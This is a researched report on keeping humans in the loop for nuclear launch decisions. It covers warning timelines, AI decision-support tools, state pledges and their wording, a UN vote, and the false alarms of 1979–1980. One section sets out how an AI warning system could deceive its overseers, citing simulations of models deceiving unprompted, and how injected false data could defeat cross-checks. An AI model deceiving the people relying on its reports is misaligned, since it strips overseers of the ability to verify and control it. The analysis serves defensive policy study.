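# The human in the loop for AI-assisted nuclear and missile launch decisions, and its dependence on honest machine reporting

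## How a launch decision is made and what the human knows only from machines

A "human in the loop" in nuclear weapons control means that no weapon fires until a person has selected or authorised the action. Several nuclear-armed governments have promised to keep such a person in place as their armed forces adopt artificial intelligence. That person would act on a report. Satellites and radars detect a launch, software sorts the signals, officers judge what their screens show, and a head of state hears the result over a telephone or video link. Neither the officers nor the head of state sees the incoming missile, so the value of the human check depends on the reports and on whether the person deciding has any means of noticing that one is false.

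Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures that inform a launch decision and carry it out. Early warning is the part that detects missile launches and reports them to commanders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites some estimates that American NC3 comprises 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, and a Congressional Budget Office projection that the Pentagon will spend $154 billion on sustaining and modernising it between 2025 and 2034. This section follows the American system step by step because far more is public about it than about its Russian or Chinese counterparts.

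### From a hot plume to a launch order

A missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States. Part of the American arsenal sits in fixed silos, and the president can choose to fire those missiles before Russian warheads destroy them. Launch on warning, which the American government calls "launch under attack", means launching nuclear forces on evidence of an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. The president alone can give the order. Lewis points out in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that the order needs no second vote and that nobody can revoke it afterwards if the alarm turns out to be false.

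The times below come from a timetable for this case by the nuclear-command specialist Bruce Blair, in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). The two right-hand columns are an inference from the procedure.

| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens | What people at this step perceive for themselves | What only machines tell them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missile's hot plume and transmits the data to warning centres | Nothing yet | That something hot is rising, and where |
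| 4 | Warning teams must state their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high | Their screens, their colleagues, what they know of the world that day | That there is a missile, how many, on what course |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and connect the advisers they can reach | Voices on a call | Everything about the missile, now at second hand |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options | The commander's words and manner | The threat, and the predicted casualties of each option |
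| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight | A second set of displays | The second detection, and the likely targets |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | The advisers' opinions | Every update on the attack |
| 17–20 | The president orders a strike and proves his or her identity with a code; the Pentagon war room sends the order | The president's voice, a matching code | Nothing new about the attack |
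| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and unlock the missiles | A short coded message and the codes in their own keeping | That there is any attack at all |
| 22–27 | American missiles leave their silos | The launch | Whether there was a reason for it |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode | The explosions | |

The bottom row shows the first moment when anyone could perceive the attack without an instrument, and by then the United States has already launched its missiles.

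The first four minutes require a good deal of judgement. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 Strategic Command manual that the Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained under freedom-of-information law. Newer rules may have replaced the manual, but it describes the work unusually plainly. Warning has three parts. Detection means picking out a launch from a background of aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means working out whether the object's course threatens the United States, its forces or its allies. Notification means passing the result to the command centres. Operators can adjust how many anomalous reports the system lets through at each stage, but the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated", according to the manual. A more sensitive setting causes more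 false alarms but lowers the risk of missing a real launch.

Hayes says officers at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado see six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift, and hundreds in a day during wars such as the current one with Iran. This practice presumably gives experienced officers a feel for what a real launch looks like. That feel is useful, but they developed it by watching the same displays whose errors they would have to catch.

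*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, describes the checks meant to keep a false signal from reaching the president. Human analysts interpret the data and ask whether an attack makes sense given the international situation. Under a rule called dual phenomenology, two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, must also confirm the warning. Then a conference brings together whatever else is known, including intelligence and reports from commanders in the field.

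These checks are real, but the short time available limits all of them. On Blair's timetable, the president is already on the line by the time the radars can begin to confirm the warning. Estimates of how long the president has to decide vary. Analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) put it at under ten minutes, Blair's figures give about seven, and Lewis estimates two or three at best. Much of the gap may come from when the count starts. Blair counts from the first briefing. If the count starts at the end of the radar window, at minute 15, his timetable leaves about two minutes to decide with data from both kinds of sensor.

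Chambers and colleagues object to this picture of a conveyor belt. They argue that launching is never the default and that a president can always wait. If only a few silos were under attack, there would be little pressure to fire, because hundreds of other missiles, the bombers and the submarines would survive. Only a massive strike on the American arsenal would force a decision within minutes, and they think such a strike is extremely unlikely. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* also notes that nothing requires a president to launch on warning. The objection is fair, and the ability to wait considerably lowers the odds of disaster. It helps little in the case that matters most here, a false report of a massive strike, because that report would create the same pressure as a true one.

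The study also reports that during the Cold War, watch cells across the government followed the routine behaviour of Soviet nuclear forces every day, so officials had a sense of Soviet intentions before any sensor reported a launch. Washington now gives this less attention. The loss bears on the analysts' first check because such background knowledge is one of the few things a person could use to judge whether a large missile attack shown on a screen is real.

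The launch crews, at the end of the chain of command, have the least information. Their codes let them confirm that an order comes from the proper authority, but not that an attack is under way. A practice order can also be mistakenly sent as a real one, and Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command did this when retransmitting a launch order.

### What "in the loop" covers

The American chain has humans in the loop at two points, because missiles launch only if the president gives the order and the crews carry it out. Looser arrangements exist for other weapons. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself but a person can intervene to stop it, and with a human *out* of the loop, nobody can. These terms describe control over the action, but not how the person came to understand the situation. A president could be fully in the loop even if software had made most of the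 judgements that shaped that understanding.

Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, builds an argument on this gap in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). He separates two terms that people often confuse. Nuclear command and control, or NC2, is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear weapons. It covers managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces once the decision is made. NC3 is the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people used to do this. A much larger set of conventional sensors, intelligence systems and networks feeds NC3 or could feed it.

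Shanahan argues that banning AI from the launch decision itself is comparatively easy but doesn't address the larger danger, "false confidence" in the information reaching leaders. For example, an analyst far from the nuclear forces might use a language model to summarise reports on an adversary's troop movements. If the summary goes into a broader assessment without attribution, and that assessment influences a briefing, the president may never learn that software had a part in it. An early error can spread through connected systems in this way. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it to be wrong, makes the error harder for anyone along the way to catch. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. He infers the danger from the connections between systems, which are not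 in doubt, but offers no case in which it has already occurred.

### Where AI is in use, and where people only suppose it is

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how existing early-warning systems detect and track possible launches semi-automatically and leave the interpretation to human operators. Machine learning is a newer addition. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. That project is not evidence that such software is in service. If the software works, it should spare operators false alarms, but an officer looking at the remaining tracks could not judge the ones it had removed.

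The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, has published the most detailed recent plan. Its solicitation, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, with bids due on 24 September 2026, calls for AI tools that combine live video, satellite imagery, radar feeds and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. New data must reach the display within five seconds, preferably two. The tools must attach confidence scores, show their reasoning and record where each piece of data came from. They must also produce alerts that suit an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop or a fully automated workflow. Such tools are AI decision-support systems, software that sorts information, identifies objects or recommends actions to a person who decides.

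The project description does not mention nuclear command, so it does not prove that AI is about to brief the president on a nuclear attack. But conventional and nuclear warning are closely connected. Hayes notes that the same infrared satellites supply both regional commanders and the strategic system, so a fault in them could affect both. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that a 2022 Pentagon strategy for linking all its forces, in which AI helps to make sense of incoming data, lists the integration of NC3 among its lines of effort.

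General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" and that AI would stay subordinate to human authority. He did not say which decisions or which software. The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear uses were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though they mentioned NC3 cybersecurity as one area where work on AI continues. Shanahan's remark of September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to integrate AI "directly" in NC3 holds only if "directly" is read narrowly, because defending the network and filtering missile tracks are part of the system even though they are not launch decisions.

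There is little evidence beyond this. The Space Force's Space Systems Command has described an application that would tell missile-warning operators what type of missile they are tracking, but only as an example of what AI could do. Hayes writes that AI applications "no doubt" supplement the warning system today, which is a guess. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* goes further and claims that the AI used in the Iran campaign is now coming to the nuclear arsenal. Its main evidence is Rhombus Power's $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions. The contract shows that the Air Force is buying prediction software, but not that any of it informs a nuclear launch decision. The article also reports that, of the product's roughly 32,000 predictions in 2023, about 25,000 were accurate and some 7,000 were not.

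### How a missile-defence crew's decision differs

Air- and missile-defence crews, such as those who operate the American Patriot system, already work closely with automated warning. A junior or middle-ranking officer decides whether to fire a conventional interceptor, and may have only seconds to do so. A wrong shot can kill the people in a friendly or civilian aircraft, but it does not destroy cities. At the least, it wastes an interceptor, and Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that these are in perpetual shortage. Failing to shoot at a real missile may kill the crew and whoever they are protecting.

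For regional missile warning, the manual that Hayes analysed puts speed ahead of certainty and explicitly accepts more false reports as a result. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to release a warning message; in a crisis the site commander may reduce that to one. Planners of the Golden Dome, the proposed missile shield for the American homeland, would start with even less human involvement. According to ExecutiveBiz's *How AI Is Revolutionizing Defense*, an Army general responsible for missile programmes expects software to make the routine choices and hand certain decisions back to a human at set trigger points. Missile-defence cases are therefore imperfect evidence about presidential launch decisions, but they are far more numerous and show what people do with a machine's report when they have almost no time to question it.

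### Four ways for a report to be false

A report is accurate if it matches what happened, and honest if it conveys what the system's own data support and omits nothing that would change the decision. A report can be honest but inaccurate, as when a satellite system mistakes solar glare for a missile plume and reports a possible launch with the low confidence its data justify. It can also be accurate but dishonest, as when software correctly reports two missiles rising from a Russian base but omits its own finding that they are heading for a test range in Siberia. A president could do more harm by acting on the second report than on the first.

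Reports go wrong for four different reasons, and the cure for one may do nothing for another.

The sensor or the software can be faulty. In 1980, a failed computer chip made the American warning system display a Soviet attack. Dual phenomenology protects well against sensor faults, because a satellite and a radar seldom break in the same way at the same moment. It protects less well against faults in the systems that process their data. The system that assesses an attack on North America combines data from both kinds of sensor, and if the combining software fails, the report can be wrong even when both sensors work. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several supposedly separate channels fail together. Under the 2011 manual, sensor sites can read their data to the warning centre by voice if the computers or data lines stop working, but someone must first notice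 that the computers are wrong.

In a misidentification, by contrast, the instruments work and the object is real. A research rocket has a hot plume and shows up on radar, so a second sensor may only confirm that something is flying, not what it is or why somebody launched it. Notice of planned launches, knowledge of the other side's habits, or political context would help more.

An outsider could also hack the warning network and inject false data to trigger an alarm, a possibility that Chambers and colleagues raise. Unlike an accidental fault, an intruder can target the channels that operators would check against each other. The software may still report honestly on the data it receives, because the data was falsified before it arrived.

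Finally, the AI system itself can deceive. Here, a system deceives when it gives the person it reports to a false belief that serves its objective and that its own data or reasoning contradict. No public evidence suggests that this has happened in a nuclear warning system, but the possibility is worth taking seriously because Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations from 2025 in which language models deceived without being instructed to. A deceptive system would be a harder problem than a broken one because it can give coherent answers when people question it. The confidence scores and transparent reasoning that the Defense Innovation Unit wants from its new tools would help an officer find an honest mistake, but they would be less help against deception because the suspect system produces them too. A record of where the data came from is more useful, provided that somebody has time to check those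 sources without going through the software.

Independent evidence reaches the human by a route that neither passes through the system being checked nor shares its faults. Putting a person in the chain does not provide it, and neither does adding a second screen fed by the same computer. The question to ask about any warning, true or false, nuclear or conventional, is what independent evidence the human had.

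## What nuclear-armed states have promised, and what the wording leaves out

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that humans will stay in control of nuclear weapons as AI spreads through their armed forces. They are the five nuclear powers that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises (the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France), India and Pakistan. The Arms Control Association's factsheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements and lists none from Israel or North Korea.

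These statements differ a good deal in how much of the decision they cover, though people often report them as a single promise. None of them clearly requires that the human be able to check what the machines report.

### How the pledges came about

An early version came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body, which recommended in 2021 that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, told ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he proposed a similar statement inside the government that year. He said defence officials found the idea weird because they couldn't see why anyone would let AI decide, and that the statement got into American nuclear policy almost because they had bigger things to argue about.

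Britain made the first public promise in its defence AI strategy of June 2022, which committed to "human political control" of British nuclear weapons regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. In August, the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint working paper to the periodic review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In October, the Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out American nuclear policy, promised a human "in the loop" for the same actions, including for the president's decisions to start and to end nuclear use.

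According to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), the State Department's original 2023 draft of an international declaration on military AI contained the wider wording, which includes "informing", but the current published version does not. In 2024, a summit on military AI in South Korea brought the wording back in a "Blueprint for Action" that the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed.

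*U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won’t Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*, which relays a Reuters report, describes an appeal by Paul Dean, a State Department arms-control official, for Russia and China to make the same promise. The article summarizes the allied pledge as a promise that only humans would decide whether to deploy nuclear weapons, which leaves out the word "informing".

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping also left it out in November 2024, when they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, then the senior arms-control official on the National Security Council staff, told ChinaTalk that this was a much simpler and less expansive statement than the American one. He wouldn't call it an agreement, because it is the same sentence in two governments' accounts of a meeting, but he counts even that as a win with China.

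The other statements followed within about two years. The table compares them with the earlier ones, using the factsheet's quotations. The two right-hand columns contain an interpretation of the wording, which the governments may not share. The Russian wording is an unofficial translation.

| Statement | Key words | Does it cover the information given to the person deciding? | What would satisfy it |
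| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control" | Not expressly | Political leaders keep the authority to launch |
| US-UK-French working paper, August 2022 | "human control and involvement" in actions "critical to informing and executing" | Yes, where the action is critical | People take part in and control each critical step |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for the same actions | Yes, where the action is critical | A person at each critical step |
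| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision" | No | A human decides |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025, section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution" | Not in these words | A person turns a key |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "ultimate responsibility"; weapons "under human control" | No | A human authorises the launch and answers for it |
| Indian statement, February 2026 | Decisions "under human control" | No | Humans decide |
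| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" | Yes | A person somewhere in the informing and somewhere in the executing |
| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Human "involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Perhaps, through "judgment" | Leaders oversee and decide |
| Pakistani reply to a UN resolution on military AI | "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Depends on "meaningful" | Unclear |

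France's own report to the 2026 conference simply pointed back to the working paper of 2022.

### One false report and ten promises

The test-range example from the previous section shows why the wording of these promises matters. Suppose the software reports the Russian launch but omits where the missiles are heading. Officers read the report and pass it on, the president believes it and orders a strike, and the crews turn their keys. Which of these promises would the United States, or any other state in its position, have broken?

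It hasn't broken the Biden-Xi statement, because a human made the decision. It also hasn't broken the quoted part of section 1638, in which Congress said that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions, because the launch crews did act. As the previous section described, the crews can confirm that an order is authentic but not that there is an attack. The principle is still worth having because it rules out a launch by software without any human action, but it doesn't address why a person carries out the launch.

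China's white paper has a different gap. It says that human control of weapons should "prevent unauthorized actions", but this wording does not cover a launch on a false warning, which is authorised if the right person orders it through the right channel.

The American, British and French working paper comes closer. The word "informing" extends its pledge beyond the president's decision to the warning officers and the software that feeds their screens, so the pledge covers the stage where the omission happened. Whether the omission breaks the pledge depends on what the humans there had to do. If involvement is enough, the pledge was kept, because the officers were involved. But the working paper also promises "control", and it's hard to see how someone controls a report with no way to tell that it is incomplete. A strict reader could infer a duty to verify from that word. Nothing in the sentence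 commits the three governments to the strict reading, and the Nuclear Posture Review, which promised only a human "in the loop", gives it less support.

The word "critical" is another weakness in the wording, because nobody would have classed the AI-assisted troop summary in Shanahan's example as critical to a nuclear decision when the analyst wrote it.

In 2022 the United States promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. Its May 2026 report drops those words and promises a human in the loop "for informing and executing" them. The Arms Control Association treats the new sentence as a reaffirmation of the old policy, and its drafters may have intended no more than that. Read literally, though, the new wording extends the promise to the analyst's summary, since the summary informs the president. It might also be satisfied by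 one person somewhere in the process, whereas the 2022 wording put a person at every critical step.

Two of the former officials involved have explained what they thought the American sentence allowed. McGuire told ChinaTalk that people sometimes misstate it as "no AI in NC3", which he called "profoundly wrong", because AI would be hugely beneficial to early warning and should be used throughout the system. Vaddi thinks AI might detect an attack sooner and give the president more time. He thinks it might also combine intelligence faster than staff can, or recommend dropping targets that other weapons have already destroyed. Under this interpretation, the sentence allows machines to produce most of what the president hears, as long as people are involved along the way.

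That is a reasonable position if the software is good, and faster detection would help with the shortage of time described in the previous section. But it makes the quality of human involvement more important. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, quotes the current head of Strategic Command as telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, where they help to analyse and interpret large streams of data. The quoted sentence doesn't mention attack warning, but analysing and interpreting data is a large part of informing a decision. The American pledge ought therefore to have some effect on this work, though what effect it has had is not public.

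The narrow wording also leaves open what happens after the first decision. McGuire insists that a human must make the initial decision to use nuclear weapons, but once the weapons are flying he expects AI to make many decisions, potentially including further nuclear use. Vaddi imagines a president, perhaps 30 years from now, approving a general option and a set of autonomous weapons that strike without separate approval for each target. He stresses that the United States has no nuclear delivery system of this kind. The Biden-Xi statement could allow this scenario, since a human would have made "the decision". The scenario is harder to reconcile with the Nuclear Posture Review, which also promised a human in the loop for all critical actions in executing the decision. The Review covered the decision to stop as well, which matters if a president learns after the first launch that the warning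 was false.

Russia's report uses the most promising word, "judgment", because judgment requires evidence, and a leader who has only one computer-generated picture has very little. The report also calls the role of human judgment "an immutable constant" despite technological progress. But it presents this as a fact about Russian practice, and the passages that Kimball and the factsheet quote describe no procedure for ensuring this.

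There is a decent argument for keeping such statements short. China rarely says anything about its nuclear policy, as McGuire points out, and it might not have agreed to a longer sentence at all, even by issuing a matching summary. A more demanding promise would also be hard to check from outside. Vaddi notes that how each country integrates AI into its military is a well-kept secret, so neither Washington nor Beijing could easily tell whether the other's officers had a second source of evidence. These are good reasons to have accepted the sentence in 2024, but weaker reasons for not going further since. As of July 2026 the Arms Control Association knew of no active discussions between the major nuclear-armed states on putting the principle into practice, and Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) still describes it as a "broad political principle" that needs operational safeguards.

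### The Pentagon's rule for other weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", comes closest to imposing a duty to check the machine, though it covers weapons in general. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, an opinion article by a former chief AI officer of the American agency that analyses satellite imagery, also quotes the directive's requirements for rigorous hardware and software verification and realistic testing.

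This is relevant to conventional missiles and interceptors. The word "appropriate" leaves the Pentagon a lot of discretion, and the appropriate level of judgment for a crew with only seconds to act could be rather low. The testing requirement is more substantial because it gives an operator some grounds for trusting a system before using it, which no nuclear pledge in the table does. But testing can't establish whether the report now on the operator's screen is true.

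The article describes a 2024 presidential memorandum as an explicit ban on AI-controlled nuclear launches and argues that it applies the directive's standard to the most extreme case. That seems to overstate what the memorandum does, because a ban on AI-controlled launches governs who or what fires the weapon but does not require any test of the software that could give the president a reason to fire.

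The directive also came up in early 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, over how the military could use the company's models. McGuire told ChinaTalk that Anthropic did not oppose fully autonomous weapons in principle and argued only that the technology wasn't ready. He took Anthropic's position and the directive, which he described as existing Pentagon policy, as signs that a flat ban on such weapons would not be militarily viable. He would accept a flat ban on full autonomy for nuclear weapons, at least for the foreseeable future, because it might add little military value.

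This dispute has little bearing on launch decisions. Both the directive and Anthropic's condition, as McGuire describes it, concern weapons that can act without a person. A language model that drafts the assessment an officer reads to the president is not a weapon, and a person must still act before a launch. The government and the company could settle their dispute either way without changing what that officer can check.

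### The General Assembly vote of December 2025

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution put forward by Mexico. It is wider than any of the national pledges in one respect, because it demands human "control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, while the national statements mostly cover decisions or weapons. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which systems containing AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to tell relevant forums voluntarily how they carry those policies out. Although the resolution uses the word "demands", General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind governments.

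Unlike the quoted national pledges, the preamble explicitly warns about false machine output. It lists malfunction, intrusion and bias among the weaknesses that could lead AI systems to produce "hallucinations and flawed, inaccurate or misleading outputs", and it names accidental nuclear use as a possible result. But the preamble only expresses concern, and none of the operative paragraphs, which say what states should do, requires the people overseeing the system to be able to recognise a misleading output. A government could assign an officer to supervise the software, give that officer no other source of information, and claim to have met the demand for oversight.

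The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), the nine against were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of these have nuclear weapons. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, notes that all nuclear-weapon states either opposed the text or abstained. This implies that China, India and Pakistan abstained, since they were not among the nine.

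The Assembly also voted separately on the paragraph about misleading outputs. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record by the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, lists the result as 104 to 7, with 47 abstentions. The paragraph received 14 fewer votes in favour than the resolution as a whole.

Switzerland supported the resolution but abstained on this paragraph during the committee stage. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate objected that malfunction and intrusion are general digital risks, not specific to AI, and that the wording might exaggerate by implying that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents. The first point is correct, and the computer chip that failed in 1980 had nothing to do with AI. But it makes little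 difference to a person looking at a false report whether AI or other software produced it. The second point is fair about the word "directly". With a human in the loop, an AI error leads to a launch only if somebody believes it, so that person's ability to check it is very important.

In their joint *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, the United Kingdom and the United States said that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They did not object to human control as such, and they repeated their promise about "informing and executing". India abstained for a similar reason. Its delegate said that humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but that AI might improve nuclear command and control and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, also abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

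American opposition probably had a broader cause as well. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States voted against a companion resolution on military AI because it might lead to a "global governance regime" for the technology, though it had supported a similar text a year earlier. This is only indirect evidence about the nuclear resolution, but it fits the pattern of that vote. Three of the six nuclear-armed states that voted no, the United States, Britain and France, had already promised human control over nuclear weapons in their own words, but were unwilling to endorse a text that would have others asking how they put the promise into practice. Egypt, which voted in favour, complained that the sponsors had given up much of their original ambition to find common ground, and that the nuclear-weapon states had still refused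 to support the text.

### Russia's objection to "meaningful human control"

Many campaigners and some governments want to close these gaps by requiring "meaningful" human control. In its reply to an earlier UN resolution on military AI, which the factsheet quotes, Russia rejected "meaningful human control" and a list of related terms as language for international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. Russia did accept human control over AI-equipped weapons as "an important constraint" and said that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for using force, but it wanted to keep several possible ways of exercising that control.

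None of the American, British, French, Chinese or Indian statements in the table uses the word "meaningful". Yet Pakistan said in its reply that some states had committed themselves to "meaningful human control" over nuclear use, and that it supported the principle. Iran praised Mexico's initiative for underscoring the need for "meaningful human control", but the adopted text doesn't contain that phrase. India cited the lack of a common understanding of some concepts as a reason to abstain. If states agree to a term but understand it differently, each can claim to comply.

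But the same objection applies to the terms Russia uses in its own 2026 report, "decisive role" and "strict oversight", which have no agreed legal meaning either. The Arms Control Association points out that there are no agreed definitions or guidelines on how states may use AI in nuclear operations. By Russia's standard, then, states could say almost nothing on the subject.

SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons reached consensus that states must retain human responsibility for decisions on using weapons. This shows that states can agree on wording about humans and weapons, but the agreement does not specify what the human must know. Responsibility determines whom a court or a parliament can blame after the event, and a president can be fully responsible for a launch ordered on a false report.

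The lack of a definition can also be a reason to write one. The General Assembly resolution calls for states to develop "common understandings", and Switzerland voted for it but complained that it doesn't address what human control specifically involves in the nuclear field.

Russia also rejected "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" as terms for agreements, which matters more for honest reporting than its rejection of the famous phrase. A rule that let a human check a machine's report would need words like these, because they describe the machine's output and where it came from. They are also easier to define than "meaningful". In its solicitation, the Defense Innovation Unit already asks suppliers for explainable and traceable output, and a buyer can test whether a product provides it. The lack of a definition in international law does not prevent a treaty from including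 the same requirements, but the parties would still need to agree on tests and on some way for one nuclear power to satisfy another without opening its command system to inspection.

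## The false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Decades before any government promised to keep a human in the loop, American and Soviet officers several times had only minutes to judge whether a computer's report of a nuclear attack was true, and each time they rejected it. Declassified documents show fairly well what the Americans checked the reports against. Evidence for the Soviet case comes mostly from interviews with one man, Stanislav Petrov, whose story changed over the years.

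NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, assessed missile warnings at its headquarters in Colorado. It sent the results to Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and to the Pentagon's main and reserve command centres. False alarms were common. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), records that in 1979 duty officers held 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. If the NORAD commander saw a possible threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior officers. That happened four times between October 1979 and June 1980. The highest level, a missile attack conference, would have included the president, and nobody had ever called one.

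Two of those four conferences concerned real objects. On 3 October 1979 a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. William Odom, the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took the call at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that he wondered how to use the four or five minutes he had left. On 15 March 1980 the possible tracks of a Soviet training launch included part of North America. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), Odom told Brzezinski that the conference ended after five minutes, once officers had established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. The other two conferences followed reports of missiles that did not exist.

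### Test data on the live screens, 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's displays showed a mass Soviet attack, with over 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that screens at four command posts showed the attack American officers had trained for, one aimed at command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Neither the size of the attack nor a comparison of the screens gave anyone a reason to doubt the warning.

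The best account from the time is *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House papers that includes a memo to Carter from Harold Brown, the defense secretary. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was spurious and began the proper alert procedures. Within 60 seconds, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed details that could not occur in a real mass attack. Staff at NORAD began to see inconsistencies at about the same time. The warning satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles. In less than six minutes the conference judged the attack false.

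Forces started moving during those six minutes. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD launched ten fighters and that the president's airborne command post took off without him. Accounts conflict on whether the alert reached the nuclear forces. Wright writes that bomber crews went to their planes, and Kimball (2019) writes that the bomber and missile forces were on full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown was better placed to know, but he also had good reason to reassure the president. According to the headline of another National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". That is hard to believe, since such a conclusion should have led to a missile attack conference.

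NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data moved into the live warning display for unexplained reasons. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote after four months of investigation that his staff could not replicate the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, an account that is still repeated but that the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request was refused for lack of funds. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, describes how NORAD got one after the incident, at a site away from the live system.

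Test data also leaked during a 6 March test, when an operator's mistake caused a ground station in Australia to transmit it as real, according to a declassified memo published by the National Security Archive. The test team recognised the error, and the memo states that the test procedures precluded any false alert.

### The chip that wrote the number 2, June 1980

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by continuously sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980, as Hart and Goldwater explain, a chip in the equipment that turned NORAD's finished analysis into messages began to replace some of the zeros with 2s, at random places in the message and on random lines. The analysis itself was correct, but NORAD's officers had no display of the messages they were sending.

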